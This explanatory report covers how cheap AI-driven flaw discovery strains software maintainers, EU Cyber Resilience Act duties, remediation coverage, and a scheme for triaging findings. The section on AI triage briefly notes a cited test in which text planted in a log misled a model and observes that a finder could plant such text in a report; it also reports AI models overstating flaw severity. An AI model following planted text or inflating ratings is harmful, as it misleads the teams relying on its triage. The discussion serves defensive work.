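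Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its developers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and rated the evidence as strong only for memory-safe languages. The share of memory errors can also fall because other flaws become more common, so the drop alone doesn't show how many memory errors Android avoided.

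The evidence also concerns new code, while many of the flaws now being found are in old code. AI can translate C into Rust, but the examples that Lbath and colleagues cite, from 2024 and 2025, were at most a few thousand lines long. A translation can also change how a program behaves, so it needs the same careful checking as a patch. Memory-safe languages also don't fix missing permission checks, such as a flaw that lets one customer open another's pictures.

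#### Removing unneeded code

Removing unneeded code leaves attackers less to exploit. In a 2013 study that Lbath and colleagues cite, researchers built versions of the Linux kernel with only what a particular machine needed, and this cut the code open to attack by 50% to 85%. In October 2026, Anthropic reported using Claude on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before giving a password.

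Neither figure measures how many flaws were removed, because the deleted code may have had more or fewer flaws than the rest. The method also works best for someone who knows exactly what a machine does. The printer manufacturer could remove support for every image format its printers never use, but the Larkpix volunteers don't know which old formats their users still need.

#### Formal verification

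A test shows only what a program does with one input, while a formal proof can rule out certain behavior for every input the proof covers. Writing such proofs used to take too much expert work for most software. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had proved 239 entry points, the functions through which data enters, free of crashes in 123 libraries.

Those proofs cover only inputs up to a set size, and the results come from the company that makes the models. Lbath and colleagues also cite research that found earlier verified systems failed mostly where they connected to unverified software. A proof also guarantees only the property it establishes. A proof that a false width can't crash Larkpix could still allow a patch that rejects every 16-pixel icon, unless somebody had also specified which pictures the library must open.

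## Who answers for flaws that are known but not fixed?

Even with automated repair, companies will keep releasing products with flaws they know about. Since September 2026, manufacturers selling in the European Union have had to report such a flaw, but only once attackers are using it. From December 2027, they will also have to fix known flaws, but most products already on the market by then will be exempt.

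Sistany argues that cheap scanning makes this gap matter more. Most unfixed flaws used to be ones that nobody had found. Now a company scans its code, records the flaw, rates it and releases the product anyway. Users are in the same danger as before, but the company can no longer plead ignorance.

### Counting what a release leaves unfixed

Sistany wants companies to calculate remediation coverage, the share of confirmed flaws that have been fixed, each time they release a product. If the printer manufacturer confirms 100 flaws in its new software and fixes 60, its coverage is 60% and it releases the software with 40 known flaws.

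In Sistany's scheme, a flaw counts once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and linked it to the release. Counting raw alerts instead would penalise a company for running five overlapping scanners. Switching off the affected feature doesn't count as a fix, though the company can list such cases separately. Developers who update their software continuously have no release date, so they would take the count whenever a person approves a change.

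A company can also raise its coverage by scanning less thoroughly. Say a slow, thorough scanner found 30 of the printer's 40 unfixed flaws. Without it, the manufacturer would have identified 70 flaws and fixed 60, which would raise its coverage to 86% without making the printer any safer. Sistany therefore wants companies to state the scope and settings of their scans next to the ratio. He admits that the ratio itself doesn't prevent cheating. He also knows of no figures for any software maker's coverage at release, so nobody can say whether coverage is rising or falling.

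### Why the leftovers are not a random sample

Teams tend to fix the quickest flaws first. If 80 of a product's 100 flaws take 3 hours each to fix and the other 20 take 40 hours each, a team with 240 hours can fix all 80 quick ones. It will then have fixed 80% of the flaws but done only 23% of the work, and all 20 slow ones will remain.

Flaws that take a lot of work to fix are often structural. A printer, for example, might accept commands from any computer on the office network because its designers assumed that all of those computers could be trusted. Fixing that means changing every feature that relies on the assumption. Attackers value the flaw because it gives them access to many features.

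Sistany himself offers a counterexample. A memory error in code that reads files from strangers is usually easy to fix, yet attackers pay high prices for it. The false-width flaw in Larkpix is one such error, and adding a single comparison fixes it. He therefore claims only that the flaws left unfixed tend to be structural.

Even that weaker claim rests on reasoning, because Sistany has no data on what companies leave unfixed. A company could test it by comparing the repair time and potential damage of the flaws it fixed with those of the flaws it postponed. If Sistany is right, AI repair tools may strengthen the pattern, because they work best on flaws that someone has already precisely identified.

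Postponed repairs also get more expensive, because a fix for a product already in use needs backporting and an extra release.

### A list that attackers want and buyers can't see

A company's list of unfixed flaws shows an attacker where to attack. Sistany considers the list more valuable than the source code, because an attacker would still have to search the code for flaws, while somebody has already confirmed and rated those on the list. Companies often keep it in the same system as their ordinary bug reports, where the same people can read it.

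Restricting access to the list of unfixed flaws takes little effort, so it makes sense even if automated discovery makes a stolen list less valuable. An attacker with a good model can search for the same flaws, but many products' source code isn't public, and the search wouldn't reveal which flaws the company has decided not to fix.

Buyers can't tell a product with three known flaws from one with 300, so a company that spends more on repairs can't charge more for its product. Economists call this adverse selection.

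A security certificate gives buyers only some of this information. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, evaluators can approve a product with known flaws if exploiting them would take a more capable attacker than the certificate covers. They score the time and expertise an attack would need, and AI reduces both. Sistany points out that certifiers revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

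### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours and send them a fuller report within 72. It must also tell affected users. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, but the reporting rules set no deadline for the fix itself.

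These rules cover products already on the market, and according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, they still apply after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. They don't cover a flaw that the manufacturer has found and rated but put off fixing, unless the manufacturer knows of an attack.

The rest of the manufacturers' duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to test their products regularly and fix flaws "without delay", in proportion to the risk. They must publish details of the flaws they have fixed but don't have to disclose the others, so buyers will still be unable to see the list of unfixed flaws. Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

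The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers duties that depend on what they know, whether or not anyone has attacked. From December 2027, they must put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to an assessment of the risks. A manufacturer that knows, or has reason to believe, that a product breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act therefore doesn't fully support Sistany's claim that, apart from laws that only require a company to have a procedure, every law reaching software makers applies only after someone else exploits a flaw.

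Different starting points leave different gaps:

| What starts the duty | Examples | How a flaw can escape |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or other harm | The Act's reporting rules, EU data protection law | Nobody is known to have exploited it |
| Running a business the law covers | EU rules requiring essential services to have a procedure for handling flaws | The company follows its procedure and postpones the fix |
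| Knowing about the flaw | The Act's ban on known exploitable flaws, CISA's patching deadlines | The company never looks for it |

The ban on known flaws covers only exploitable ones, meaning those an attacker could use under practical conditions. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a flaw is exploitable. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the ban and the repair duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. Many of the flaws AI is now finding are in such products.

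Mayoral-Vilches points out that a product can pass the test at its launch because nobody has found its flaws, and an AI agent might find one a week later for about $100. He concludes that the launch test has lost its meaning. That goes too far, because the duties to test and repair continue throughout the support period, normally at least five years. He also expects regulators to judge companies less on whether they fixed every flaw and more on whether they set sensible priorities and recorded their reasons. That seems likely, since the Act ties repair to risk.

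### Does a duty to fix known flaws reward not looking?

Sistany calls a company's duty to fix every flaw it finds "a tax on looking". A company with that duty may be better off finding fewer flaws.

For example, this could happen to a company whose product has 100 undiscovered flaws, each of which would cost $6,000 to fix. Leaving one of the ten serious flaws open would cost the company $30,000 on average, and leaving one of the other 90 open would cost it $1,000. Scanning is nearly free.

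| Choice | Cost of repairs | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and fix the ten serious flaws | $60,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Scan and fix all 100 | $600,000 | $390,000 | −$210,000 |
| Don't scan | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With no legal duty to fix flaws, the company scans and then fixes the ten serious ones. If the law makes it fix everything it finds, its cheapest choice is not to scan, so the ten serious flaws stay open and users are less safe than they would be without the law.

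A duty limited to serious flaws avoids this, because the company still gains $240,000 by scanning. The EU has removed part of the incentive not to look by tying repair to risk. The duty to test regularly and the words "reason to believe" also make ignorance a weaker excuse. But the Act sets no standard for how thorough the tests must be, so a company could run a shallow scan every month and find little.

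Attackers' use of AI also raises the cost of not knowing about flaws. If the average loss from each minor flaw rose above about $3,300, the company would gain by scanning even if it had to fix all 100, though it would still need enough engineers to do the work.

A compliance specialist argued to Sistany that the reporting rules will lead companies to fix known flaws early so that they never have to send a 24-hour warning. Sistany accepts that this may change which flaws a team fixes first, but says it doesn't increase the number the team can fix. The incentive could also lead teams to fix shallow flaws that outsiders are likely to find before structural ones that would do more damage.

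### An independent record of findings

Sistany would let an outside party see the findings before the law attaches duties to them. CISA already does this with US civilian agencies. It first required them to report the flaws on their machines through a monitoring dashboard, automatically or by hand every two weeks. It later set repair deadlines that can start when a flaw appears on the dashboard. An agency that scanned less would report fewer flaws, and CISA could notice.

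No authority has a comparable view of software makers. Under the Act, a manufacturer must document the flaws it learns of and hand over that documentation if a regulator gives reasons for asking. The manufacturer can be fined for misleading answers, but it still writes the record itself. Sistany suggests that an auditor, a certification body, a trusted third party or a customer with a contractual right could receive the findings directly.

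Measuring a software maker's backlog of unfixed flaws would be harder than measuring a US agency's. An agency's scanner mostly matches installed software against published flaws, which a computer can do. A software maker's findings are unpublished, and someone has to judge whether each one is real. Auditors with that skill would come from the same small group of people needed to check and repair flaws, so an audit that took much of their time could add to the backlog it was meant to measure.

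A more serious objection is that a database of unfixed flaws from hundreds of companies would be a far more valuable target for attackers than any one company's list. The European Union already recognises a smaller version of this risk. It requires reported flaws that have no fix to be shared only on a strict need-to-know basis, and it lets national teams delay passing reports on in exceptional cases.

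An auditor could hold less sensitive data, such as the number of findings by severity and a hash of each one. The hashes would stop a company from quietly rewriting its records, but not from leaving a finding out. To catch omissions, the auditor would also need the scanners' logs, or would have to run an occasional scan and compare the results.

Sistany expects that if a law attached duties to knowledge without an independent record, the companies it covers would find fewer flaws. He says he would be wrong if they didn't. The Act could test this prediction from December 2027. Researchers would need figures from before that date on how much companies scan, because they can't tell from published CVE records alone whether companies are searching less or their software is safer.

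### Customers, insurers and courts

Customers could act soonest because they don't need to wait for a new law. A hospital could ask its supplier for coverage at release, the scope of the scans and the number of serious flaws left. CISA's June directive directs US agencies to review their contracts, and the agencies could use those contracts to make similar demands of their suppliers. Under the Act, any buyer can set stricter requirements than the Act does, and governments buying products should consider how suppliers handle vulnerabilities.

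A large hospital group that asks a software company what percentage of its known flaws it has fixed may get an answer, but a small web shop probably won't. Buyers who choose the company with the highest percentage would reward those that scan less and so find fewer flaws, so they should ask about the scans first.

Insurers could charge careless companies more, but Sistany notes that they would have to base premiums on a quantity nobody reports. Courts don't need that number, but they can act only after someone has been harmed. Under the EU's product liability rules, a record showing that a company rated a flaw as serious and shipped the product anyway would be strong evidence against the company. That gives companies a reason to fix serious flaws, but also a reason not to record them. The Act says that merely sending a report doesn't increase a company's liability, but this doesn't excuse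 the earlier decision not to fix the flaw.

### What unpaid maintainers owe

The two Larkpix volunteers owe nothing under the Act, which covers only software supplied as part of a commercial activity. They can accept donations as long as they don't intend to make a profit. If they began selling support for more than it cost them, they could count as manufacturers. That risk might discourage some projects from seeking the income they need.

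The printer manufacturer will be responsible for the Larkpix code in its new printers. From December 2027, it must take care when choosing components, even free ones. If it finds a flaw in Larkpix, it must tell the volunteers, deal with the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it writes. This puts the duty on the company that earns money from the software. But if 50 manufacturers scan the library, the volunteers could receive 50 reports of the same flaw, although some should come with a patch.

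The Act gives lighter duties to "stewards", the foundations and companies that provide sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. From December 2027, stewards will need a written security policy and will have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. They will report through the same online platform as manufacturers, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Regulators can't fine them for breaking the Act.

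Many people in open source may not know which group they belong to. Three months before reporting began, OpenSSF warned that 66% of practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and unready for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*).

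## How could a queue of cheap findings be run?

A team that can't fix everything has to decide what to work on next and what to do with the findings it never reaches. Scheduling theory has a good rule for choosing the order, but the rule works badly when findings keep arriving faster than the team can fix them, so a workable scheme needs several additions to it.

### Harm prevented per hour of work

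Suppose a team has two flaws to fix. Flaw A does 10 units of harm for every hour it stays open and takes 40 hours to fix. Flaw B does 3 units an hour and takes 4 hours. Many teams would start with A because it does more harm per hour.

| Order | Harm from A | Harm from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 × 40 = 400 | 3 × 44 = 132 | 532 |
| B first | 10 × 44 = 440 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 452 |

Starting with B makes A wait 4 extra hours, which costs 40. Starting with A makes B wait 40 extra hours, which costs 120. The team should therefore start with the flaw that has the highest value of

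harm per hour left open ÷ hours of work to fix.

That is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. W. E. Smith proved in 1956 that this order is best for a fixed list of jobs, and D. R. Cox and W. L. Smith later applied the idea to queues in which new jobs keep arriving. Queueing theorists call it the cμ rule, where *c* is the cost of waiting and *μ* is the rate at which a worker completes that kind of job. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rule is optimal for a single worker who can interrupt one job for another, as long as *c* doesn't change.

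The harm from leaving a flaw open changes over time, for example when its finder publishes the details. An extended version of the rule uses each flaw's current harm, so if a flaw is almost harmless until publication on day 90, a team following it starts work on day 90, which is too late. Li and colleagues instead use the harm the flaw is likely to do a little later, and they look further ahead when the team is busier. If 15 such flaws arrive each month and the team can fix 20, the average look-ahead is 6 days. With 19 arrivals, it is a month. Their rule did better than the existing rules in their simulations, but the formula works only while flaws arrive more slowly than the team can fix them.

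### What goes wrong under lasting overload

When two repairs prevent the same harm, the rule puts the shorter one first. Dong and Ibrahim (2021), in *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers*, studied shortest-first in a large, permanently overloaded queue whose customers eventually give up. Jobs below a certain length start at once, and longer jobs never get served. The cut-off is the length at which the shorter jobs alone use up all the capacity. No other order completes more jobs, so a manager who counted completed repairs would think the team was doing very well.

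The model treats all jobs as equally important, but long repairs also get delayed in a queue ranked by harm prevented per hour of work. A 40-hour repair gets ahead of a 3-hour one only if it prevents more than 13 times as much harm. Structural flaws, which tend to need long repairs, can therefore wait forever if flaws with quick repairs keep arriving.

Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2010) found a better rule for overloaded queues that jobs can leave without being served. It multiplies the usual score by the average time a job would stay if it were never served. A flaw can leave the queue without a repair if, for example, the project deletes the code that contains it. Suppose two flaws each do 10 units of harm a month and take 5 hours to fix, but the project will delete the code containing the first in about 2 months and the code containing the second in about 40. The usual rule ranks them equally,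 but fixing the first prevents about 20 units of harm, or 4 per hour of work, while fixing the second prevents about 400, or 80 per hour.

This rule still depends on estimates of harm and hours, and both are poor. The inspectors who reviewed the US vulnerability database found that their own specialists gave a flaw identical ratings only 12% of the time. Repair times are also hard to predict. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined 1,672 resolved issues from the tracker used by Apache's open-source projects. The mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median, because a few issues took extremely long. These times include waiting, so they overstate the hours of work. Statistical models that used a project's history and backlog could tell a slow issue from a fast one 66% to 69% of the time. Looking up the project's median time did nearly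 as well, so a team probably gains little from elaborate forecasts.

Another difficulty is that people have different skills. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) gives an example with two workers and two kinds of job. The cμ rule assigns both workers to the same kind, and a worker takes a job of the other kind only when fewer than two jobs of the favoured kind remain. The queue for the other kind can keep growing even when a better division of the work would have kept both queues under control.

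### A month with 300 candidates and 400 hours

The hypothetical scheme below combines the scheduling rule with practices from software, medicine and banking. No one has adopted it as a standard, and its numbers are invented. The team has 400 hours a month, and finders' AI tools produce 300 candidate flaws in its software.

| Task | Hours | What the team does in an average month |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 80 | Checks 160 reports and confirms 120 flaws |
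| Urgent lane | 90 | Fixes 7 flaws in 63 hours |
| Main queue | 120 | Fixes 30 flaws, plus 6 in the urgent lane's spare time |
| Structural repairs | 80 | Fixes 2 flaws |
| Closing | 10 | Records reasons for closing 114 findings |
| Audit | 20 | Re-examines 20 closed findings |
| **Total** | **400** | **Fixes 45 flaws** |

#### Before the team sees a report

The finders try to reproduce each candidate and merge duplicates. In the example, they drop 60 candidates that they can't reproduce and merge 80 duplicates into other reports, which leaves 160. Each report includes a working demonstration, so the team needs half an hour to check it.

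If the team had to check all 300 candidates itself at an hour each, it would have only 100 hours left, enough for 25 four-hour repairs. The scheme shifts the checking to the finders, who can automate much of it. Someone who can't safely demonstrate a flaw, such as a leaked key, should still be able to ask a person to look at it.

Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders who use AI send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix. They also want finders to publish how many targets and reports each result came from. A maintainer could then see whether a finder's one impressive flaw came from 10 reports or 1,000.

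#### The urgent lane

The urgent lane is for flaws that attackers are already using and serious flaws that outsiders can reach over the internet. About seven arrive each month and take nine hours each, or 63 hours in total. The team reserves 90 hours because urgent flaws don't arrive evenly.

Stucke's model of the Apache data shows why the spare hours matter by estimating how long critical issues would take if the projects reserved part of their capacity for them.

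| Capacity reserved | Share of the reserve in use | Estimated average time to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7% | 90% | 640 days |
| 25.4% | 70% | 137.5 days |
| 35.5% | 50% | 46.7 days |

Critical issues actually took an average of 265 days, so by this estimate a reserve that is too small would be worse than none. The median was only 17 days, so a reserve would mostly help the few issues that take years. Nobody has tried the policy on these projects, and the model assumes that anyone can work on any issue. The example team's 90 hours would be 70% in use, as in the middle row.

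The assumption that anyone can do the work matters. When Stucke required each Apache project to use its own people and reserve at most 25% of their capacity, only 49.5% of critical issues reached a project that could keep up with them. Letting projects borrow people with relevant experience raised the share only to 53.1%. At Qt, which makes tools for building applications, borrowing raised it from 12.8% to 98.1%. At the database maker MariaDB, it stayed at 14.2% because the people who could help were already too busy. A team should work out who can fix which parts of the code before relying on a total such as 90 hours.

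#### The main queue

The team ranks the other flaws by the harm a repair would prevent over the code's remaining life, divided by the hours the repair would take. Since these estimates are poor, broad categories are enough. The team could give each flaw a harm score of 1, 10 or 100 and a repair time of 2, 8 or 40 hours, then adjust the score for known attacks, exposure and reachability.

The team fixes 30 flaws in its 120 hours, at four hours each. It can usually fix about six more in the 27 hours left over from the urgent lane, and it puts that work aside if an urgent flaw arrives.

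#### A reserved share for structural repairs

Setting aside a fifth of the team's time allows two 40-hour structural repairs, but the team could complete 20 ordinary repairs in those hours.

The argument for the reserve is that the harm estimates probably understate the harm from structural flaws. A faulty assumption about which computers to trust can keep producing new findings as the product gains features, and a score based on today's findings leaves those out. If the estimates were correct, the reserve would make users less safe, because it would take hours from repairs that prevent more harm per hour. Neither Stucke's results nor the scheduling papers show that a fifth is the right share to reserve. Stucke's reserve is for critical issues, whether or not they need structural repairs.

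In the example, three structural flaws arrive each month and the team fixes two, so the backlog grows by 12 a year. The team keeps the unfixed flaws on a separate list with their arrival dates instead of closing them.

### Closing findings without fixing them

The team rejects 40 of the 160 reports because they don't describe real vulnerabilities. It also closes 74 reports of real flaws because it won't have time to fix them. For each of the 114, it records a reason and the conditions for reopening the report.

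For a Larkpix flaw that crashes the program on a rare picture format, the note might give the reason as "crash only, format switched off by default." The volunteers would reopen the finding if someone showed that the crash lets an attacker run code, or if a product that accepts pictures from strangers turned the format on. Attacks, public attack code and an approaching publication date are also good reasons to reopen a finding. Software can watch for specific conditions like these, which it couldn't do if the note only said "low priority."

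Closing the report of a real flaw without fixing it doesn't make anyone safer, so the flaw still counts as unfixed. The team's remediation coverage for the month is 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. If the team counted only the open queue, it would seem to have nearly caught up, as NIST seemed to after relabelling its records. The finder also needs to know that the report was closed without a fix, because the details may become public at the end of the disclosure period. From December 2027, a manufacturer covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may have to fix some flaws that this scheme would let it leave unfixed.

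The team can publish its reasons for rejecting reports, but it should keep the list of real unfixed flaws private. Even then, the flaws may not stay secret. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a bug found with an AI model as already public.

### What an audit of closed findings can show

Each month, someone other than the person who closed the findings re-examines 20 of them, chosen at random, and spends an hour on each. This auditor looks for serious mistakes, meaning flaws that belonged in the urgent lane.

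After three months, the team has audited 60 of its 342 closed findings. If it finds no serious mistakes, it still can't conclude that there are none. Suppose 5% of all closed findings were serious mistakes. The chance that a random sample of 60 would contain none is about

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

A clean result therefore makes a rate much above 5% unlikely, but it can't rule out a rate slightly below that. A 5% rate would mean about 17 serious flaws among the 342. As a rough rule, the highest plausible rate after a clean audit is 3 divided by the number of findings checked, so lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 checks, or 15 months at this pace. If the team finds one serious mistake in the 60, the true rate could be nearly 8%.

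The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every serious flaw. If the auditor misses half of them, the same clean result is consistent with an error rate of almost 10%. An audit this small can reveal a badly broken triage process, but it can't show that individual decisions are safe.

### Attackers who read the criteria

If the team always ignores the same kinds of flaw, attackers can concentrate on those. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for alerts about possible attacks. Its solution is to choose partly at random which alerts to investigate.

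Suppose a team can investigate only one of two kinds of alert each day. A missed attack does 6 units of damage if it is kind X and 4 if it is kind Y. If the team always investigates X, attackers use Y and do 4 units of damage every time. If it investigates X on a random 60% of days and Y on the rest, either kind of attack does 2.4 units of damage on average. Attackers can know the percentages without knowing which kind the team will investigate that day.

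Tong and colleagues calculate such a mixture for many kinds of alert by repeatedly working out the attacker's and defender's best responses to each other. In tests on intrusion and fraud detection, their method did better than the alternatives against attackers of this kind.

Random selection gives less protection in a queue of flaws than in a queue of alerts. An alert that the team ignores today may be the only trace of an attack that succeeds today, so attackers have to guess in advance whether the team will check it. A flaw that the team leaves unfixed this month is still there next month, and an attacker can often test whether it still works. If the team spent 12 of its 120 main-queue hours on randomly chosen flaws that it had closed without fixing, it would fix three of that month's 74, which would hardly deter attackers. Random selection is more useful in the audit, because staff and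 finders can't predict which decisions someone will review.

Attackers could also flood the urgent lane with plausible reports. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), a study of how to choose which database alerts to audit, combines a random order with a limit on the auditing budget for each type of alert. The example team could similarly limit the hours it spends checking unconfirmed reports from one source or about one component. It would have to lift the limit as soon as it confirmed an attack, or attackers could use it to delay a repair.

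### Inflated severity

Finders can overstate a flaw in good faith. The outside firms that reviewed Anthropic's findings agreed with only 56% of Claude's critical ratings. If a critical rating were enough to put a flaw in the urgent lane, many ordinary flaws would end up there.

Even rejected claims use up time. Suppose 14 exaggerated reports reach the lane each month and each takes an hour to reject. The lane's spare time falls from 27 hours a month to 13. In the simple queueing model from earlier, halving the spare time roughly doubles the wait for genuine emergencies.

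The finder's rating should therefore not decide which reports get urgent treatment. The team can ask for evidence of an attack, or a demonstration that a stranger can reach the flaw and do serious damage with it. Pesoli and colleagues treat proving a flaw's impact as separate work from confirming that the flaw exists. Finders who ask for urgent treatment should prove the impact themselves. The team can also compare each finder's past claims with its own ratings and give less weight to finders who regularly exaggerate. It still has to check any report that attackers are already using a flaw.

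### When AI triage repeats the finder's mistakes

Many teams will use an AI model to check reports from another AI model. If both were trained on similar data, they may miss the same things.

Suppose a discovery model and a triage model each wrongly rate 10% of serious flaws as minor. If their errors are independent, only 1% of serious flaws get past both. If the triage model always repeats the discovery model's errors, it catches none of them, and the figure stays at 10%.

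The closest evidence on shared errors is from research on running several versions of a program side by side so that a mistake in one doesn't matter. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three versions written by AI models gave only 43% of the benefit of independently written ones. If the same fraction applied to triage, which nobody has tested, the second model would cut the error rate from 10% to about 6%, not to 1%. They also cite a test in which AI triage missed at least 40.4% of the alerts from real attacks in one scenario. In another test they cite, text planted in a log misled a model. A finder could plant similar text in a report.

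An audit by the same kind of model could approve all these mistakes. The auditor should be a person or use a different method, such as running the proof of concept against a real product that contains the code. The team can also test its triage by slipping in reports of serious flaws whose correct rating it already knows. If triage rates 5 of 20 such flaws as minor, the team knows that triage is underrating serious flaws, even if its random audits found no errors. The test flaws must be recent enough that they weren't in the model's training data.

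### Adapting the scheme to drugs and banks

A drug regulator can't ask a doctor to reproduce a patient's reaction, so it would start by merging duplicate reports and filling in missing details. It would use the urgent lane for possible deaths and sudden clusters. It could rank other signals by the number of patients affected, how badly the drug might harm them, and the hours of review needed. It would use the reserved share for suspected harms that need a long study, such as effects that take years to appear.

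European reviewers already close weak candidates and reopen them when new reports arrive. Auditing a random sample of the closed candidates would let them estimate how many real side effects they dismiss. EMA's reviewers closed 894 candidates without validation in 2025, so even if an audit of 60 found no mistakes, there could still be about 40 among the 894. The regulator could publish its criteria because it has no adversary who would exploit them.

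Banks fix their own problems, so a supervisor's scarce hours go into examining banks, checking their corrections and preparing enforcement. The supervisor would treat threats to a bank's ability to pay depositors as urgent, and would reserve a share of its hours for weak management, which rarely looks urgent until it is too late.

A supervisor could set a date for each serious finding by which someone must either confirm the correction or decide on enforcement. It shouldn't close the finding just because time has run out. Under such a rule, Silicon Valley Bank's six liquidity findings could not have stayed open for 16 months without a decision. Because a bank would know the criteria, the supervisor should re-examine a random sample of reported corrections.

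### Signs that the scheme is failing

The team should decide in advance what would make it change the scheme. The limits below are judgments for the example team, not measured standards.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Closed flaws that attackers later use | Any attack that met none of the conditions for reopening |
| Urgent lane | More than 85% of its hours in use for two months running |
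| Structural flaws | The oldest one has waited more than a year |
| Audit | More than one serious mistake in 60 |
| Known flaws in triage tests | Triage underrates more than one in ten |
| Real flaws left unfixed, whether open or closed | The total harm score keeps rising |

The table omits the number of repairs because a team can raise it by choosing only quick repairs, which is how structural flaws came to be neglected.

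The last measure would probably set off a warning in the example, because the team leaves 75 real flaws unfixed each month, or 900 a year. It may be leaving the right ones, but the scheme can't remove the shortage of capacity to fix them.

### Published alternatives

CISA's June 2026 directive, with its four questions and set deadlines, is much simpler. CISA (2026) recommends the approach to organisations outside government too. A team doesn't have to estimate damage or hours, so two people are more likely to reach the same answer. But the deadlines don't depend on how much work a team already has. Stucke points out that a company can't tell from a deadline whether the people responsible have time to meet it.

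Putting the most severe issues first is simpler still. When Stucke replayed past work in that order with the same total capacity, critical issues would have spent an estimated 227 fewer days in the queue at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla. Less severe issues would have waited longer. The replay also assumes that people could switch freely between issues in the same project.

Stucke also suggests limiting how much work a team accepts at once. When the queues of two Apache projects stopped growing and began to shrink, the median time that critical issues stayed open fell from 47 days to 15 in one project and from 277 to 71 in the other. After allowing for changes in comparison projects, Stucke estimates that the shift shortened the time by 90 to 116 days. These results can't show that a limit would have the same effect, because they cover only two projects, whose queues may have shrunk for other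 reasons. A limit also leaves flaws waiting with their finders instead of in the team's queue, which makes users no safer.

A small project such as Larkpix doesn't need the whole scheme. Its volunteers could ask for reproduced reports, use CISA's questions to pick out the urgent ones, and give a one-line reason for each finding they close. With only a few reports a month, they could review every closed one instead of a random sample. They would still need to set aside time for structural repairs, because a steady supply of quick fixes can take up all the evenings of two volunteers, just as it can take up all of a large team's time.
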